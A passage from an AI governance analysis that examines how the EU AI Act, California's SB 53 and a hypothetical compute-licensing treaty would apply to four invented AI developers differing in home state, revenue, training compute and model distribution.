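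The AI Act is less clear. Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's 2024 questions and answers also deny these models the exemption for internal use.

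The Act may not cover internal use, because its operative articles apply to placing a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone else. The Act also excludes research and testing before that point. But an AI *system* can come under the Act when a company puts it into service for its own use in the Union. A developer whose staff in Paris rely on an internal coding agent therefore has more reason to worry about compliance than one whose staff are all in Sudland. Until a court decides, a developer that uses a very powerful model internally in Europe would be unwise to assume that the Act does not apply.

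### Four invented developers

Suppose an AI treaty requires each party to license training runs above 10²⁵ operations in its territory and to test models before anyone sells them there. Norland and the EU have joined, and Sudland has not. None of the four developers below has signed a code.

| | Home state | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Norland | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | Customers in Norland, the EU and California |
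| Birch | Sudland | 3 × 10²⁵ | $800 million | Customers in Sudland, the EU and Norland |
| Cedar | Sudland | 5 × 10²⁶ | None; it lives on investors' money | Its own staff in Sudland |
| Dogwood | Sudland | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | Anyone, by free download |

#### Alder: a party state and no code

Alder needs a licence from Norland before it trains its model, because Norland's law implements the treaty. In Europe it must meet all the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, and California law classes it as a large frontier developer. Norland's regulator could stop the training, the Commission could fine Alder up to about $90 million, and California could seek $1 million for each violation. Other parties to the treaty could complain about Alder only to Norland's government.

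A developer that refuses to sign the EU's code still has these duties. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) note in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the Commission may give the code "general validity" across the EU by approving it. The effect on a company that had refused to sign is unclear, but departing from the code would probably become harder to justify.

If the treaty let Norland opt out of licensing, Norland could still keep its licensing law, and Alder would benefit only if it persuaded the government to repeal that law. The opt-out would not affect the AI Act or SB 53. The remaining gaps in coverage depend mostly on Norland, for instance on whether it exempts military models or employs enough inspectors.

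Changing one fact at a time shows which choices matter most to Alder:

| What changes | Effect on Alder's duties |
|---|---|
| Alder signs the EU code | The same legal duties, with an easier way to show compliance |
| Alder moves its company, staff and data centres to Sudland | No licence for training, but the duties in the EU and California continue |
| Alder stops selling in the EU | It avoids most AI Act duties for future models, but still needs Norland's licence |
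| Norland leaves the treaty | Norland may repeal the licensing law, but Alder must obey it until then |

Whether a developer like Alder signs a code matters much less than what its home state decides and where it does business. But a company can influence its state's decision. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects developers in non-member countries to lobby against joining, because they would share in the profits of racing ahead but not bear the losses from a disaster. It also expects developers in countries considering membership to resist rules that would let foreign competitors undercut them. If Sudland stays out because its largest developer wanted it to, that decision is partly the developer's.

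#### Birch: a non-party state and customers in member states

Birch needs no licence to train its model in Sudland. But to sell in the EU, it must appoint a representative, prepare the documentation, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Norland will also test the model before sale. The Commission could fine Birch up to about $24 million. SB 53 does not cover Birch even if it starts selling in California, because its training run is too small.

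As in the earlier market-ban example, Birch's choice depends on the members' share of its sales. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and meeting the members' rules costs $50 million a year, it will comply only if members account for more than a quarter of its sales.

A written opt-out from the treaty would change nothing for Birch, since Sudland has no duties under it. A waiver like the one India received from the Nuclear Suppliers Group might matter more. The treaty's members could let Birch buy restricted chips in return for inspections, which would give them some information about its training. The EU would have to change its own law to release Birch from the AI Act.

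The members can't do much about what Birch does only in Sudland. Birch could sell them a cautious version of its model and keep a more powerful one for customers at home. A thief could also steal a model before it was ready for sale, when no member had tested it yet.

#### Cedar: a non-party state and no customers

Cedar has the largest model of the four and the fewest legal duties. It sells nothing abroad, so members' product rules don't apply. Its staff use the model only in Sudland, so the AI Act covers little of what Cedar does. Sudland's ordinary law applies, but it does not require a licence or a test. Sudland's government has a general duty not to knowingly let Cedar harm other countries, though it may know very little about what Cedar is doing.

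Dependence on foreign markets therefore does not explain Cedar's position, and dependence on supplies explains it only for a time. A chip of the kind Nvidia sold in 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Cedar's training run would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days

With 100,000 chips, that is about 145 days. Buying or powering that many chips in secret is hard, so the supplying countries could refuse the sale or demand inspections before the purchase. Once Cedar has the chips, it can train one model after another until the chips wear out. If it rents them in Norland instead, Norland can stop the work at any time.

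Members could offer Sudland special terms in return for information about Cedar, but Cedar has no duty to be exempted from. Sudland could act against Cedar most directly. Chip-exporting countries could refuse to supply replacement chips, and the UN Security Council could act if none of its permanent members objected. Unless one of them acts, Cedar can train a model, use it to design the next one and suffer an accident without having to tell any foreign government.

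The home state's choice matters more for Cedar than for Alder or Birch, because hardly any other law applies to it. If Sudland joined the treaty, Cedar would need a licence for its next training run. But Sudland would also need a law that covered developers without revenue. In California, Cedar would have to report serious incidents, but it would be exempt from the safety framework and risk summary requirements because it earns less than $500 million.

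#### Dogwood: published weights and no foreign office

Dogwood trained its model with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the AI Act presumes systemic risk and the open-source exemptions do not apply. If Dogwood puts the weights on a public site where Europeans can download them, the Commission will probably regard the model as placed on the EU market. Dogwood would then need a representative and a risk assessment, and would have to meet the Act's other requirements for such models. If Dogwood had used only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, it would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data but no representative, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

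The Commission could fine Dogwood up to €15 million but would probably struggle to collect the money. It could also request a recall, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A popular hosting site might delete its copy, which would make the model harder to find but leave the copies on other computers.

The law can still apply to European companies that build on the model. Orrick notes that a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, but only for its own changes. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes a provider when its changes take more than a third as many operations as the original training, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Dogwood's model. Most companies use far fewer to adapt a model.

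Some uses are illegal whatever the licence allows. The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans the sale or supply of AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, and its recitals mention open-source releases. But a file of weights is a model, not a complete system, so the ban may apply only to whoever adds the software people use to run it.

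If Dogwood excluded Europe, as Tencent did, it might pass the provider's duties to any company that brought the model into the EU, but the same people could still download it. It would be more useful for the members to offer Dogwood a conditional exemption, giving it computing power in exchange for testing the model before publication. After publication, nothing the members withheld could bring the model back.

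Market and supply restrictions have almost no effect on Dogwood, because it earns little abroad and will not need more chips for a model it has already finished. Sudland, its home state, loses most of its influence on the day Dogwood publishes the model, because it can punish the company but can't stop foreigners from using their copies. If Sudland then joined the treaty, its new law could apply to Dogwood's next model, but people could still misuse the old one without needing anything more from Dogwood or Sudland.
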